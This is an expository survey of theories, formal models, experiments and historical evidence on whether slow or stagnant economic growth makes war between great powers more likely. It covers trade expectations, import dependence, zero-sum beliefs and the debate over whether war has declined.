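A government that depends on foreign markets must also forecast whether they will stay open. Scholars in the liberal tradition argue that trade discourages war because fighting would interrupt it. Realists, who start from each state's need to protect itself, reply that dependence makes a state vulnerable and gives it a reason to seize what it needs. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argued in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that dependence favours peace when leaders expect trade to stay open and war when they expect to lose it.

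In his reply to three reviews of the book, published in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016), Copeland gives the example of a country that produces 100 without trade and 110 with it. If the country specialises and its partner then cuts off trade, output falls to 85, because the country no longer makes many of the goods it had been importing. Copeland measures the country's dependence as the full drop of 25, from 110 to 85.

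If q is the probability that trade stays open, expected output in peace is 85 + 25q. Suppose leaders think war would leave them with the equivalent of 95, after allowing for its costs and the chance of defeat. They prefer peace if q is above 0.4 and war if it is below, even though current trade is the same in both cases. A less dependent country, whose output would be 102 with trade and 97 after a cut-off, would never choose this war. Dependence thus makes expectations matter more, whether good or bad.

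Growth can affect those expectations in several ways. *On Economic Interdependence and War* (Morelli and Sonno, 2017) lists six developments that, according to Copeland, may make a country a less reliable trading partner. They include its fear of the other side's economic growth and the exhaustion of its own raw materials. A fast-growing country may therefore provoke the trade restrictions it fears. On this theory, a slowdown everywhere would be dangerous if governments responded by closing their markets. Bagwell and Staiger's tariff model gives some reason to expect governments to do so in recessions.

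Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that a country cut off from trade can learn to make the missing goods again and return to its former level of 100. Copeland replied that its rivals might have reached 120 or 130 by then, which would leave it dangerously weak. This is a good answer if the world economy is growing, but in a stagnant world the rivals would not pull ahead in the meantime, so losing trade should be less frightening.

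Other critics doubt that the theory is as new as Copeland claims. Benjamin Fordham thinks the theory improves the liberal argument, in which countries that went to war always stood to lose future trade. Erik Gartzke argues that in Copeland's logic it makes no difference whether countries already trade or only expect to, because either way their potential losses are in the future. If they are right, the theory could still be correct, but it would belong to the liberal tradition.

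Copeland tested the theory on 40 periods of crisis or war between great powers (states strong enough to fight any other and to shape politics beyond their region) from 1790 to 1991. Because nobody had surveyed the leaders about their expectations, he relied on documents and historians' work. According to the passage quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Why great powers fight, and why they cooperate*, economic interdependence played a moderate to strong part in 30 of the 40 periods. Morelli and Sonno report that Copeland found his theory fit almost all of those 30, whereas realist theory fit about a third and liberal theory a tenth. Fordham gives the success rate as 86.7%, which corresponds to 26 of the 30.

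The figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because all 40 periods contain a crisis or a war. Fordham points out that the list omits relations between Britain and the United States after their 1895–96 dispute over Venezuela, so if trade helped keep the peace there, the count could not show it. Copeland tried to reduce this problem by checking whether tension rose and fell with expectations in the years before each crisis, but those years all ended in a crisis too. Fordham also criticises how the book divides history into cases. It counts the Cold War as eleven cases and the wars of the French Revolution as one, and a different division would give a different percentage.

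Morelli and Sonno ran a statistical test that included peaceful pairs of countries. They measured each pair's trade with each other as a share of their total imports, and found fewer military disputes between neighbours that depended more on each other. This favours the liberal view, although the test measures current trade rather than what leaders expect. Copeland's cases are good evidence that fear of losing markets and materials often preceded great-power crises, but they cannot show how often governments had the same fear and stayed at peace.

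### A strong state that holds back a weaker one

Copeland's theory leaves open why a trading partner would not simply promise to keep its markets open. Monteiro and Debs explain this with another commitment problem. In their model, a strong state (the hegemon) can affect a weaker state's (the challenger's) access to resources and markets. The challenger decides how much to invest, and the hegemon then takes as much of the proceeds as it can without provoking a war. The share the challenger keeps therefore depends on its chance of winning a war, so a weaker challenger invests less.

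For example, suppose an investment of I produces output of 20√I. A country that kept all its output would invest 100 and produce 200, for a net gain of 100. A challenger with a 30% chance of winning a war expects to keep only 30% of any extra output, so it invests 9 and produces 60. Under peace, the two countries together therefore gain 51, which is 49 less than if the challenger had invested 100.

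| Challenger's chance of winning next year | Investment | Output minus investment | Waste under peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 51 | 49 |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 25 |
| 80% | 64 | 96 | 4 |

After a war the winner can invest without fear of losing the proceeds, so this waste ends. In the two-year version of the model, war breaks out if δ times next year's waste exceeds the discounted cost of fighting over both years. With δ at 0.95 and a combined cost of 15 a year, that cost is about 29. The discounted waste is about 47 in the table's first row, 24 in the second and 4 in the third, so war breaks out only in the first row, where the challenger is weakest.

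In Fearon's model, a rising state has every reason to wait. In Monteiro and Debs's model, a challenger whose chance of winning is about to rise from 20% to 30% may still fight now, because 30% is too low to protect its investments. If it expected to reach 50% next year, there would be peace. Monteiro and Debs use this result to explain why Germany and Japan went to war in 1941 with the United States, whose economy was much larger, even though both had been gaining on it. The model shows only that no deal suits both sides, so either side could start the war.

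In this model, the effect of a slowdown depends heavily on its cause. Victory would remove the obstacle if the hegemon is slowing the challenger's growth by denying it oil or credit, but would not help if investment has become less productive everywhere. If the same investment now yields only 14√I, the waste in the table's first row falls from 49 to 24, which is too little to justify the war. A general slowdown therefore makes war less likely, provided the cost of fighting does not also fall.

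Monteiro and Debs expect peace to be more secure when the challenger has its own economic sphere of influence, or when international trade rules make it expensive for the hegemon to single out one country. Both limit how much the hegemon can take. In the version of the model without a final year, these limits matter because the more the hegemon takes, the less the challenger has to spend on future military strength.

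### Growth that depends on imports

Bonfatti and O'Rourke (2014), in *Growth, Import Dependence and War*, show how a country can become richer relative to its rival and still grow weaker. In their model, an industrial follower is catching up with a leader. Civilian goods and armies both require raw materials, and the follower imports more and more of them because its own supply does not keep pace with its industry.

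If the leader cannot stop those imports, the follower's chance of winning a war equals its share of the two countries' combined industrial capacity. That share rises as it catches up, and only the leader may have a reason to start a preventive war. If the leader can blockade the follower in wartime, the follower has to equip its army from raw materials produced at home. Its chance of winning is then proportional to

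√(home supply of raw materials relative to the prize × own industry relative to the leader's).

Suppose the follower's industry grows from 50% to 60% of the leader's, an increase of a fifth, while its home supply of raw materials falls by 30% relative to the prize. Its chance of winning is multiplied by √(1.2 × 0.7), or about 0.92, so a 25% chance falls to 23%. If the home supply fell by only 10%, the chance would rise to 26%. The follower therefore expects to become stronger only if its industrial growth outweighs its growing need for imports.

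A blockade would also hurt the follower's consumers, and the harm increases with imports. The leader can use the threat of a blockade in negotiations even if it never imposes one. The follower may therefore decide to fight before it becomes more dependent on imports, even if its chances of winning a war are steady.

In this model, a slowdown in the follower alone could be dangerous. If the follower stops catching up while its home supplies keep shrinking, the leader has less to fear, but the follower has more reason to attack. If the two countries get through the catch-up period without a war, and industry and raw materials then grow at the same rate in both, war never breaks out. This holds whether that rate is high or zero, as long as war would leave the two countries worse off in total. This result is the clearest formal support for the view that equal stagnation would not lead to preventive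 war.

The follower may try to escape its dependence by conquering a country that produces raw materials. Conquest can remove the follower's reason to attack the leader, but it may also make the follower so strong that the leader attacks first. The leader could instead give up its ability to impose a blockade, but in the model this is worth considering only if the follower is becoming more dependent quickly and catching up slowly.

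Bonfatti and O'Rourke do not test their model statistically, because wars between a leading power and its challenger are too rare. Of the cases they discuss, they think the model best fits Japan's decision to attack in 1941 and is much less useful for explaining why the First World War began. They chose these cases partly because historians had already written about the role of import fears in them, so the cases illustrate the model more than they test it.

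### Growth as a cause of expansion

In the models above, states fight because they expect losses or because others are holding them back. An older group of theories traces conflict to growth itself. In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), Robert Gilpin argued that a state tries to change the international order when it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. As it grows richer it can afford more, so it seeks territory, influence or better terms of trade until further expansion costs more than it brings in. Meanwhile, the dominant state's spending on armies and allies tends to rise faster than its income. Eventually the order no longer reflects the distribution of power, and Gilpin thought that a great war had usually resolved this mismatch.

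Uneven growth causes the trouble in this theory too, so a slowdown that affected all states equally should help preserve the existing order. But it would not help a dominant state whose military costs kept rising after its income stopped growing. Copeland's book shows Gilpin's influence. Richard Maass, another contributor to the exchange published by McAllister and colleagues, notes that both writers link a state's strength to its ability to keep its economy growing.

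Nazli Choucri and Robert North gave domestic growth an even larger role in *Nations in Conflict* (1975), a statistical study of six European powers between 1870 and 1914. In their account, a growing population with advancing technology needs more resources. A country that cannot find enough at home looks abroad, through trade and investment or colonies and troops. They called this tendency to expand "lateral pressure". Where two expanding countries meet, they get into disputes, build up their armed forces and look for allies.

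If this is right, an end to growth should reduce the pressure to expand, but it would not remove the needs that earlier growth created. A large economy that has stopped growing still uses about as much oil as it did the year before, and if its own wells run dry, it has to get more from abroad.

Of these theories, Copeland's most directly links slower growth everywhere to a higher risk of war, though the danger comes from governments closing their markets. In the others, much depends on which country slows down and whether the gaps between growth rates narrow.

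| Theory | Slowdown in one state | Slowdown everywhere | Fast but uneven growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive war (Fearon, Powell) | Safer if the rising state slows; more dangerous if its rival does | Safer if growth gaps narrow; otherwise little change | More dangerous if power shifts quickly |
| Trade expectations (Copeland) | More dangerous if leaders expect to lose markets or supplies | More dangerous if governments close their markets | Peaceful while trade seems secure; dangerous if rivals restrict it |
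| Hegemon holding back a challenger (Monteiro and Debs) | More dangerous if the hegemon causes the slowdown | Safer if investment becomes less productive everywhere | Dangerous while the challenger remains weak; safer as it gains strength |
| Dependence on imports (Bonfatti and O'Rourke) | If the follower slows, the leader has less reason to attack, but the follower may have more | No war if industry and raw materials grow at the same rate in both countries | The leader may attack, or the follower if its imports are open to blockade |
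| Changing international order (Gilpin) | More dangerous if the dominant state slows; safer if the challenger does | Safer if relative strength stays the same and the order remains affordable | More dangerous |
| Lateral pressure (Choucri and North) | Less pressure to expand from that state | Less new pressure, though existing needs remain | More dangerous where expanding states meet |

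## Experiments and surveys on growth, conflict and zero-sum beliefs

Researchers can't make randomly chosen countries stagnate to see which go to war, but they can run similar experiments with players in a game. They can also ask people who grew up in good or bad times how they see the world. *War and Peace* (Jiang, Villeval and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct experiment on growth and conflict, conducted with 296 students at Shandong University in Jinan, China.

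### A game between a rising and a declining power

The students played in fixed pairs for 21 periods. In each period, a pair divided a "pie" of tokens, which the researchers later exchanged for cash. Each player chose, without knowing the other's choice, to maintain the status quo or to challenge it. If both maintained it, they split the pie equally. If either challenged, a tenth of the pie disappeared and the players divided the rest in proportion to their strength. Each challenger also paid 1% of the original pie.

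Player A, the rising power, started with a strength of 0.2 and gained 0.03 every period until it reached 0.8, while Player B's strength fell from 0.8 to 0.2. The researchers varied only how the size of the pie changed over time. It rose from 10,000 tokens to 30,000 in the growth version, stayed at 20,000 in the constant version, and fell from 30,000 to 10,000 in the decline version. The pies totalled 420,000 tokens in every version. Because power shifted at the same speed in all three, the comparison isolates the effect of growth that both sides share, whereas theories of preventive war are mostly about growth that favours one side.

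In period 1, B can challenge and take 80% of the remaining 90%, which is 72% of the original pie, or 71% after paying for the challenge. B would get 50% under peace.

| Version | Pie in period 1 | B's payoff from peace | B's payoff from challenging | A's payoff if only B challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 10,000 | 5,000 | 7,100 | 1,800 |
| Constant | 20,000 | 10,000 | 14,200 | 3,600 |
| Decline | 30,000 | 15,000 | 21,300 | 5,400 |

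In every row, B earns 42% more by challenging. More generally, a player with strength s gains from a challenge if 0.9s − 0.01 is more than 0.5, that is, if s is above about 0.567. The size of the pie doesn't affect this threshold because it cancels out. B is that strong in periods 1 to 8 and A in periods 14 to 21.

Looking ahead makes no difference to players who care only about money. In the last period, A gains by challenging no matter how B has behaved, so B cannot prevent that challenge by holding back earlier. The same reasoning applies to period 20 and each earlier period. Self-interested players should therefore fight in 16 of the 21 periods, or 76.2% of the time, in all three versions.

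### What the students did

| | Growth | Constant | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periods with conflict | 58.4% | 67.8% | 73.7% |
| B's challenge rate while stronger (periods 1–8) | 55.0% | 67.8% | 77.9% |
| A's challenge rate while stronger (periods 14–21) | 75.0% | 89.5% | 86.2% |
| Players who always challenged while stronger | 37.0% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Players who never challenged while stronger | 20.0% | 13.0% | 8.3% |

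Conflict was least common in the growth version of the experiment and most common in the decline version. If the pie's trend had no effect, a gap at least that large would turn up in about one in 90 experiments (p = 0.011). A gap at least as large as the one between the growth and constant versions would turn up in a third of experiments (p = 0.333), so the experiment does not establish that an end to growth without decline increases overall conflict. The difference between the constant and decline versions was borderline (p = 0.050).

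The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of nine percentage points between growth and standstill, because each version had only about 50 pairs and the pairs varied a great deal. The result therefore does not prove that the two have the same effect.

Some narrower measures do differ between growth and a constant pie. Once A became the stronger player, it challenged 75.0% of the time with growth and 89.5% with a constant pie (p = 0.007). The share of players who challenged at every opportunity while stronger was also much lower with growth (p = 0.002). These measures exclude the middle periods, when neither player had much to gain from a challenge, so they may show differences that are not visible in the overall rate.

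The gap was less clear on other measures. While B was stronger, it challenged less with growth than with a constant pie, but the difference narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.058). Neither the share of players who never challenged while stronger (p = 0.182) nor B's choice in the first period differed significantly. With so many comparisons, a few are likely to look significant by chance. The more detailed results make it plausible that standstill is worse than growth, particularly in how a rising power behaves after overtaking its rival, but the evidence that decline is worse than growth is stronger.

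### Restraint as an investment

A challenged less in the last eight periods of the growth version, when the pie was between 23,000 and 30,000 tokens, than in the last eight periods of the decline version, when it was 17,000 or less. Jiang and colleagues considered whether players simply fight harder over larger pies, but that would have produced the opposite result. Differences in accumulated wealth cannot be the main explanation either, because B's behavior already differed between the versions in period 1, before anybody had earned anything.

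Their own explanation is that many people dislike attacking somebody who has never attacked them. In their model, A suffers a psychological loss from challenging only if B has never challenged. B can then hold back while it is strong, hoping A will do the same later. A calculation from the game's rules shows that whether B gains from holding back depends on how the pie changes.

| Version | What B gains by challenging in periods 1–8 | What B loses if A challenges in periods 14–21 |
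|---|---|---|
| Growth | 11,340 tokens | 48,940 tokens |
| Constant | 18,480 tokens | 36,080 tokens |
| Decline | 25,620 tokens | 23,220 tokens |

When the pie is growing, B can hold back at a small loss early on to protect a much larger share later. When it is shrinking, holding back is not worthwhile for B, even if it guarantees that A will never challenge. The constant version lies in between. B should keep the peace in that version if it expects A's reluctance to challenge to be worth more than 2,580 tokens per challenge, compared with 1,875 in the growth version. Both amounts are tiny in cash, about 0.57 and 0.42 yuan.

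The reasoning resembles that of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where growth makes later payoffs larger relative to the temptation to defect now. In both cases, zero growth is not a threshold. With a constant pie, B still has about twice as much to lose later as it can gain now, and cooperation becomes pointless only when the pie shrinks fast enough.

The students' behaviour gives the model some support. When B challenged in period 1, A's later rate of challenging as the stronger player was about 34 percentage points higher. The computer paired players at random, so it is unlikely that the more aggressive As happened to meet the more aggressive Bs. Pairs that began with a conflict had conflict in 78.0% of the remaining periods, compared with 37.7% for pairs that began in peace, although this difference partly reflects how aggressive B already was. The researchers call this part of their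 analysis exploratory, and another experiment would have to test the model.

The game also differs from world politics in ways that affect the result. The growing pie triples in 20 steps, an average of about 5.6% per step, and the shrinking pie loses two-thirds of its value. Neither change resembles a rich country's growth falling from 2% to zero. The players knew exactly how large every future pie would be. Fighting cost at most 12% of one period's pie and left later pies untouched, so the stronger player could profit from it repeatedly, whereas a war between great powers could ruin both for decades. The status quo was an equal split, even when B was four times as strong as A. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that people might judge a challenge differently if the existing shares were unequal, as they usually are between an established power and a newcomer.

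### What Americans expect

In January 2025 the same researchers surveyed 813 Americans, chosen to match the population in age, gender, ethnicity and political affiliation. Each respondent read two scenarios for the world economy over the coming decades, one of continuous growth and one of continuous decline. For each scenario, they estimated the chance that tensions between the United States and China would escalate into conflict within ten years. The average estimate was 31.6% for growth and 44.5% for decline.

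Respondents who see both scenarios may guess that the researchers expect different answers. Comparing only answers to the first scenario each person read reduces this problem. Those answers averaged 34.1% and 43.4%, a gap of about nine points instead of thirteen.

None of the scenarios described stagnation, but when respondents chose the global trend most likely to bring major powers into conflict, 60.3% picked decline, 22.8% growth and 17.0% stagnation. Stagnation falls between the other two, so few people would be likely to pick it for either extreme, and only 15.3% thought it the least likely to bring conflict. Still, the answers are no evidence that Americans see an end to growth as especially dangerous. They are also beliefs about war, which could be wrong. But if many people do expect decline to bring conflict, that belief might itself matter, because a government that expects its rival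 to turn aggressive has more reason to arm.

### Experiments on scarcity and shifting power

Jiang and colleagues know of only one earlier experiment on scarce resources and conflict between groups, by Safarzynska and Sylwestrzak (2021), which did not vary the players' future prospects or their relative strength. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2023) studied preventive attacks in a two-stage bargaining game, in which a player may attack because it fears a rival's future strength.

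Tingley's experiment (2011) fits least well with the simple claim that a valuable future keeps the peace. Jiang and colleagues report that its players repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and that commitment problems could get worse when the future mattered more. This fits Fearon's model, in which patience makes a declining state more likely to attack. In the Jinan game a valuable future had the opposite effect. One likely reason is that a challenge there settled only one period's division, so B could not use its early strength to secure a larger share permanently. If a single victory could secure that share, a growing pie would make early war more attractive to B.

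### Foster's image of limited good

People in the experiments can see how much there is to divide, but outside the laboratory they have to judge for themselves whether somebody else's gain is their loss. The anthropologist George Foster, who worked in rural Mexico but also drew examples from many other parts of the world, argued in the 1960s that many societies share an "image of limited good". People who hold it assume that the amount of wealth is fixed, so anybody who gets ahead must have taken something from somebody else. Researchers connect the idea with envy, fear of the evil eye and accusations of witchcraft.

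Where land and livestock are scarce and technology hardly changes, the assumption may be roughly correct. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, tested whether Foster's idea also applies in a rich industrial country. They surveyed about 20,400 US residents between October 2020 and July 2023 and asked how far each agreed with four statements:

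- An ethnic group that gets richer generally does so at a cost to other groups.
- If people without American citizenship do better economically, American citizens generally lose.
- If one country makes more money from trade, the other generally makes less.
- If one income class becomes wealthier, other classes usually pay for it.

People who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, even though Democrats agreed more than Republicans with the statements about ethnicity, trade and income, while Republicans agreed more about citizenship. Chinoy and colleagues combined the answers into an index from 0 to 1. They did not ask whether the winners gain as much as the losers lose, so a high score can also mean that a person sees the world as negative-sum.

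Answers to such questions depend a good deal on wording. Tolkin (2022), in a conference paper on measuring zero-sum thinking, cites research by Roberts and Davidai in which Americans were more likely to say that China's growing wealth makes America poorer than that America's growing wealth makes China poorer. In a zero-sum relationship, both would be true. Some answers that look like economic beliefs may therefore express a fear of losing to a particular rival. Tolkin also found that thinking about sport, which involves competition but no threat or shortage, made people's answers more zero-sum.

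### Growth in childhood and zero-sum thinking

Younger Americans score higher than older ones on Chinoy and colleagues' index of zero-sum thinking, and they also grew up with slower growth. Before 1970, the pretax income of the poorer half of the population grew by 12% to 88% a decade. Since then, the change per decade has ranged from a 5% fall to a 14% rise. These figures closely match the scores of successive birth cohorts. But a survey of one country within three years cannot separate the effect of growing up during slow growth from the effect of being young, and today's young people might think differently at 60 even if growth never recovered.

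Chinoy and colleagues therefore used the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries the same questions since the 1980s. Respondents place themselves on a ten-point scale between "People can only get rich at the expense of others" and "Wealth can grow so there's enough for everyone". The researchers could calculate average growth in output per person during the first 20 years of life for 91,029 respondents. They compared people of different ages within the same country and survey, and controlled for anything that affected everyone born in the same year.

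People who had grown up with faster growth were less zero-sum. The estimated slope is −0.372, with a standard error of 0.099, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The effect is small, however. One extra percentage point of growth is 0.01, and

0.01 × −0.372 = −0.00372.

An extra percentage point of growth every year for 20 years lowers the score by about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. A fall in growth from 2% to zero would raise it by about 0.007, and a fall from 5% to zero would raise it by only 0.019, roughly a sixth of one step on the ten-point scale.

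The true effect may be somewhat larger than estimated, because a single question measures a worldview imprecisely and national averages don't show who received the growth. In the American survey, answers to this question had a correlation of only 0.18 with the four-question index. But the true effect would have to be far larger than estimated for a slowdown to turn a mostly positive-sum population into a zero-sum one.

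If childhood matters most, the change would also come slowly. Twenty years after growth stopped, only people aged 20 or younger would have lived entirely without it. Older people would still have the outlook they formed in better times, unless adult experience also changed their minds, which the estimate does not cover.

Beliefs may also outlast the conditions that produced them. In the model in *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* (Gavrilets and Seabright, 2025), the more accurate belief spreads when people meet at random, because it serves them better. Inaccurate beliefs can survive if people mostly meet like-minded people or conform to those around them, and leaders can benefit from keeping such communities apart. If the model is right, people might keep cooperating for some time after growth ends, or keep distrusting each other after it returns.

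### Moving up and moving down

A family's own fortunes seem to matter too. Chinoy and colleagues asked respondents to rate their household's income relative to other families, on a five-point scale from far below average to far above it, and to do the same for the households in which they, their parents and their grandparents grew up. For each step respondents had risen since childhood, they scored about 0.022 lower on the index. Rises in earlier generations had effects of similar size. Measures of mobility based on occupations instead of remembered incomes gave the same general result.

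Most of the relationship came from differences in how far families had risen. People who had moved down were not clearly more zero-sum than people who had stayed where they were. These results fit the argument about stagnation better than the Jinan experiment does, because they suggest that people become distrustful when they miss out on gains, even if they lose nothing.

Mobility in this sense measures rank, though, so it can be high or low whether or not the economy is growing, and not every family can rise at once. If rising makes people less zero-sum and falling has little effect, then more movement in both directions would reduce zero-sum thinking on average even without growth. A stagnant society might therefore have some control over how zero-sum its citizens become, but this is speculative because the survey did not follow the same people over time.

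Zero-sum beliefs in the survey also varied with other family experiences. Immigrants and their children and grandchildren tend to score lower than other Americans. Black Americans with enslaved ancestors score higher than other Black Americans, which makes sense if families remember whether others grew rich at their expense.

### From zero-sum beliefs to support for conflict

Patricia Andrews Fearon and Friedrich Götz studied more than 10,000 people in six countries and found that a zero-sum outlook discourages cooperation even when everybody would benefit from it, according to UBC Psychology's *New research*. Gates Cambridge's *What does it mean to see the world as a zero-sum competition?* (2024) quotes Andrews Fearon's suggestion that the belief may help create "the very scarcity and hostility" that people expect. If so, stagnation could reinforce itself, much as Thurow thought. However,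 people who see life as zero-sum may refuse to cooperate without wanting to use force.

In the American survey, zero-sum thinkers were more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration. Among people without recent immigrant ancestors, going from the lowest to the highest possible zero-sum score corresponds to a rise of about 0.17 on a 0-to-1 index of anti-immigrant attitudes. If growth affected the two zero-sum measures equally, a fall from 5% growth to zero throughout childhood would raise anti-immigrant attitudes by about 0.019 × 0.17, or 0.003, through increased zero-sum thinking. Slow growth may well affect these attitudes in other ways, but if these estimates are even roughly right, zero-sum thinking cannot explain much of the effect.

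Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, describe an experiment by Mutz and Kim, who told Americans about a trade policy that would create a given number of jobs at home and varied what happened to jobs in the partner country. Most respondents supported the policy as long as Americans gained. Those who saw trade and employment as zero-sum were more opposed to it when the partner gained as well, even though a stagnant economy most needs deals that benefit both sides.

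Yeung and Quek's own experiment, run during the trade war between the United States and China, suggests that this competitiveness has limits. When both countries gained from a policy, respondents wanted their own to gain more. When the other country would lose, concern about its losses offset that preference, even if the other country was China.

Support for a trade war can also change much faster than a worldview formed in childhood. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* reports that support for higher tariffs on Chinese goods fell from 55% of Americans in the autumn of 2024 to 38% about a year later, when 74% of Republicans but only 16% of Democrats were in favour. The council did not measure zero-sum thinking, but given this gap, party loyalty probably had more influence than any general belief about whether trade is zero-sum.

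Evidence on military force is more limited. Chinoy and colleagues found that zero-sum thinkers were more likely to support spending on national defence, but they were also more likely to support gun rights and legal abortion, and the researchers leave the reasons for later work. *A Warrior Society* (Różycka-Tran, Jurek and colleagues, 2019) compared how strongly 5,520 students in 30 countries agreed with eight statements such as "Life is like a tennis game". Average agreement was higher in countries that spent more on their armed forces, but the link was no longer significant once the researchers took civil liberties into account.

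Even a firm correlation would be hard to interpret, because dangerous neighbours may lead people to see the world as a struggle and their governments to buy weapons. A government can also spend on an army without wanting to use it. Growth leaves much of the variation between countries unexplained. India and Vietnam had some of the highest average scores, although both economies had grown rapidly throughout the students' lives. This does not contradict the estimate from the World Values Survey, which compares people within countries.

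The argument about stagnation also needs a link between zero-sum thinking and political violence. Andrews Fearon, Götz and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-sum mindset and its discontents*, examined how this outlook can lead people to act in ways that use up resources and increase hostility. According to Chinoy and colleagues, that work looked at distrust of democratic institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom. Hostility and distrust both fall well short of violence. Landry, Druckman and Willer (2023), in *Need for Chaos and Dehumanization Are Robustly Associated with Support for Partisan Violence*, asked about violence directly. Their exploratory study singled out a wish to see the existing order collapse and a tendency to regard opponents as less than human. Either trait could accompany zero-sum thinking, and a study would have to measure all three in the same people to find out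 which one matters.

*Zero-sum beliefs and the avoidance of political conversations* (2024) argues that people who see politics as zero-sum avoid discussing it because they expect any discussion to end in hostility. In a stagnant society, this could mean fewer quarrels at first, but also fewer chances for opponents to find a deal that suits them both.

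## Societies before modern economic growth

Before about 1800, output per person rarely grew for long anywhere. A common estimate for the world between 1500 and 1820 is 0.05% a year, at which incomes would take about 1,400 years to double. These centuries are the only long record of near-zero growth. They were full of wars, but they also included long periods of peace, when growth was also close to zero.

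### Land and conquest in a Malthusian economy

Economists call most of these societies Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, the English clergyman who set out the idea in 1798. In them, population growth absorbs gains in output, so income per person hardly rises over the long run. Suppose 100 people live off land that yields 100 units of food, and each needs 1 unit to live and raise a family. A better plough raises the yield to 120. Each person now has 1.2 units, and more children survive. If the population then grows by 0.5% a year, it reaches 120 after about 37 years, and each person is back to 1 unit.

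If a new plough lets both output and population grow by a fifth, people end up no better off than before. But a ruler with 120 taxpayers can keep more soldiers than a ruler with 100, so states could still gain strength at different speeds while their people stayed poor.

Gartzke (2023), in *Economic Freedom, Development and Casualties in Interstate Conflict*, points out that farmland largely determined how many people a premodern country had and how much its ruler could collect from them. Rulers could gain both much faster by conquest than by waiting for growth. A kingdom with 100 fields that seizes 20 more of the same quality raises its harvest by 20%. The same increase takes about 365 years at 0.05% annual growth and about nine years at 2%. Foster's villagers, who thought of wealth as fixed, were nearly right about land.

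Conquest could enrich ordinary people as well as kings. Gat (2019), in *Is War Declining*, notes that tribute from the empire supplied half of Athens's budget under Pericles and helped pay for a navy that employed many citizens. But conquest was risky, and war debts ruined Spain in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and France in the eighteenth.

Malthus thought that abundance could make fighting worse. In a passage that Gartzke quotes, he wrote that the Tartars fought bloodier wars than the Arabs because they had richer soil and more cattle, so their raids brought in more plunder. This fits Fearon's bargaining model, in which a more valuable prize makes war more likely if the cost of fighting does not rise with it.

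### Gat's argument that growth made peace pay

Azar Gat, a political scientist at Tel Aviv University, argues that industrial growth changed this calculation. By his figures, output per person has risen 30 to 50 times since the industrial revolution began, so people can get rich without taking anything from their neighbours. Factories also produce for sale, and a neighbour ruined by war can buy less. As the leading powers industrialised, their foreign trade grew twice as fast as their GDP, and by the early twentieth century exports and imports together came to about half of GDP in Britain and France. Where trade is open, a country can also buy what a territory produces without ruling it.

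Gat argues that war declined because countries could earn more by staying at peace, and he rejects the commonly held view that it declined because it became more destructive. Athens lost between a quarter and a third of its population in the Peloponnesian War, and Germany lost between a fifth and a third in the Thirty Years War. Both are larger shares than Germany lost in the two world wars combined.

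His main evidence is that wars became less frequent from around 1815. In the following century, wars among industrialising countries were about a third as frequent as in earlier centuries. Austria and Prussia, neither of them a democracy, fought between a quarter and a third as much as they had in the eighteenth century. The three longest periods without war between modern great powers have all come since then: 1815 to 1854, 1871 to 1914, and the years since 1945.

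Gat attributes most European wars between 1815 and 1945 to nationalism and ethnic tension. He also blames the world wars on the return of protectionism. From the late nineteenth century, the great powers raised tariffs and divided up much of the world, and in the 1930s they closed their empires to outsiders. Germany and Japan, which had little territory, then saw conquest as a way to secure markets and materials. This argument is close to Copeland's theory of trade expectations. It implies that closed markets are the danger, whether or not economies are growing.

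The first peace fits Gat's argument poorly because in 1815 Britain was the only great power that had gone far with industrialisation. Russia, Austria and Prussia were still overwhelmingly agricultural. Exhaustion after the Napoleonic Wars and the great powers' new habit of settling disputes at conferences could together explain the peace, even if growth played no part. The peace of 1871 to 1914 fits his argument better, although it ended while most of the great powers' economies were still growing.

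### Doubts about the decline of war

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, doubted that war has declined. His book *Only the Dead* (2019) was largely a reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argued that violence has fallen over the centuries. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), Braumoeller found no downward trend in the incidence or deadliness of war over the past 200 years, apart from a drop in new conflicts at the end of the Cold War.

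Braumoeller, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019), wrote that, apart from jumps during the world wars, the median rate of conflict initiation quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then fell by more than half. World income per person rose several-fold while that rate was climbing. His data include uses of force well short of war, so they do not directly contradict Gat's figures on wars between industrialising countries, but they make it hard to believe that growth was a strong force for peace everywhere.

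Braumoeller also looked at the largest wars over five centuries. The Mershon Center's *An End to War?* gives an average of two systemic wars per century, or a 2% chance in any year, and 150 years as the length of peace needed to establish a trend. If the risk is always 2%, the chance of 70 years without such a war is 0.98⁷⁰, or about 24%, so a peace of that length could easily be luck. For 150 years the chance is just under 5%, the usual threshold for statistical significance.

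Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 against a model in which a new war is equally likely to begin in any year. In the model, each war's size is drawn at random from the same distribution, which has many small wars and a few enormous ones. He defined large wars as the quarter with the most battle deaths, at least 26,625 each.

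| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10.1 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The decades after 1940 look peaceful mainly in comparison with the world wars, and they differ little from the nineteenth century. Clauset simulated histories using a model of war that did not change over time. In 62% of them, there was a stretch of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars, so such a model can easily produce a peace like the recent one. He estimated that this peace would have to last about another century before it could be statistically distinguished from chance.

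Clauset acknowledges that the small sample makes a real change hard to detect, and that other research offers substantial evidence of a trend toward peace. His data also begin eight years after 1815, the date Gat gives for the break, so they cannot show whether wars became rarer then. And he counts wars worldwide, whereas Gat's claim concerns countries that were industrialising, so Gat could be right even if the worldwide number of wars has not fallen.

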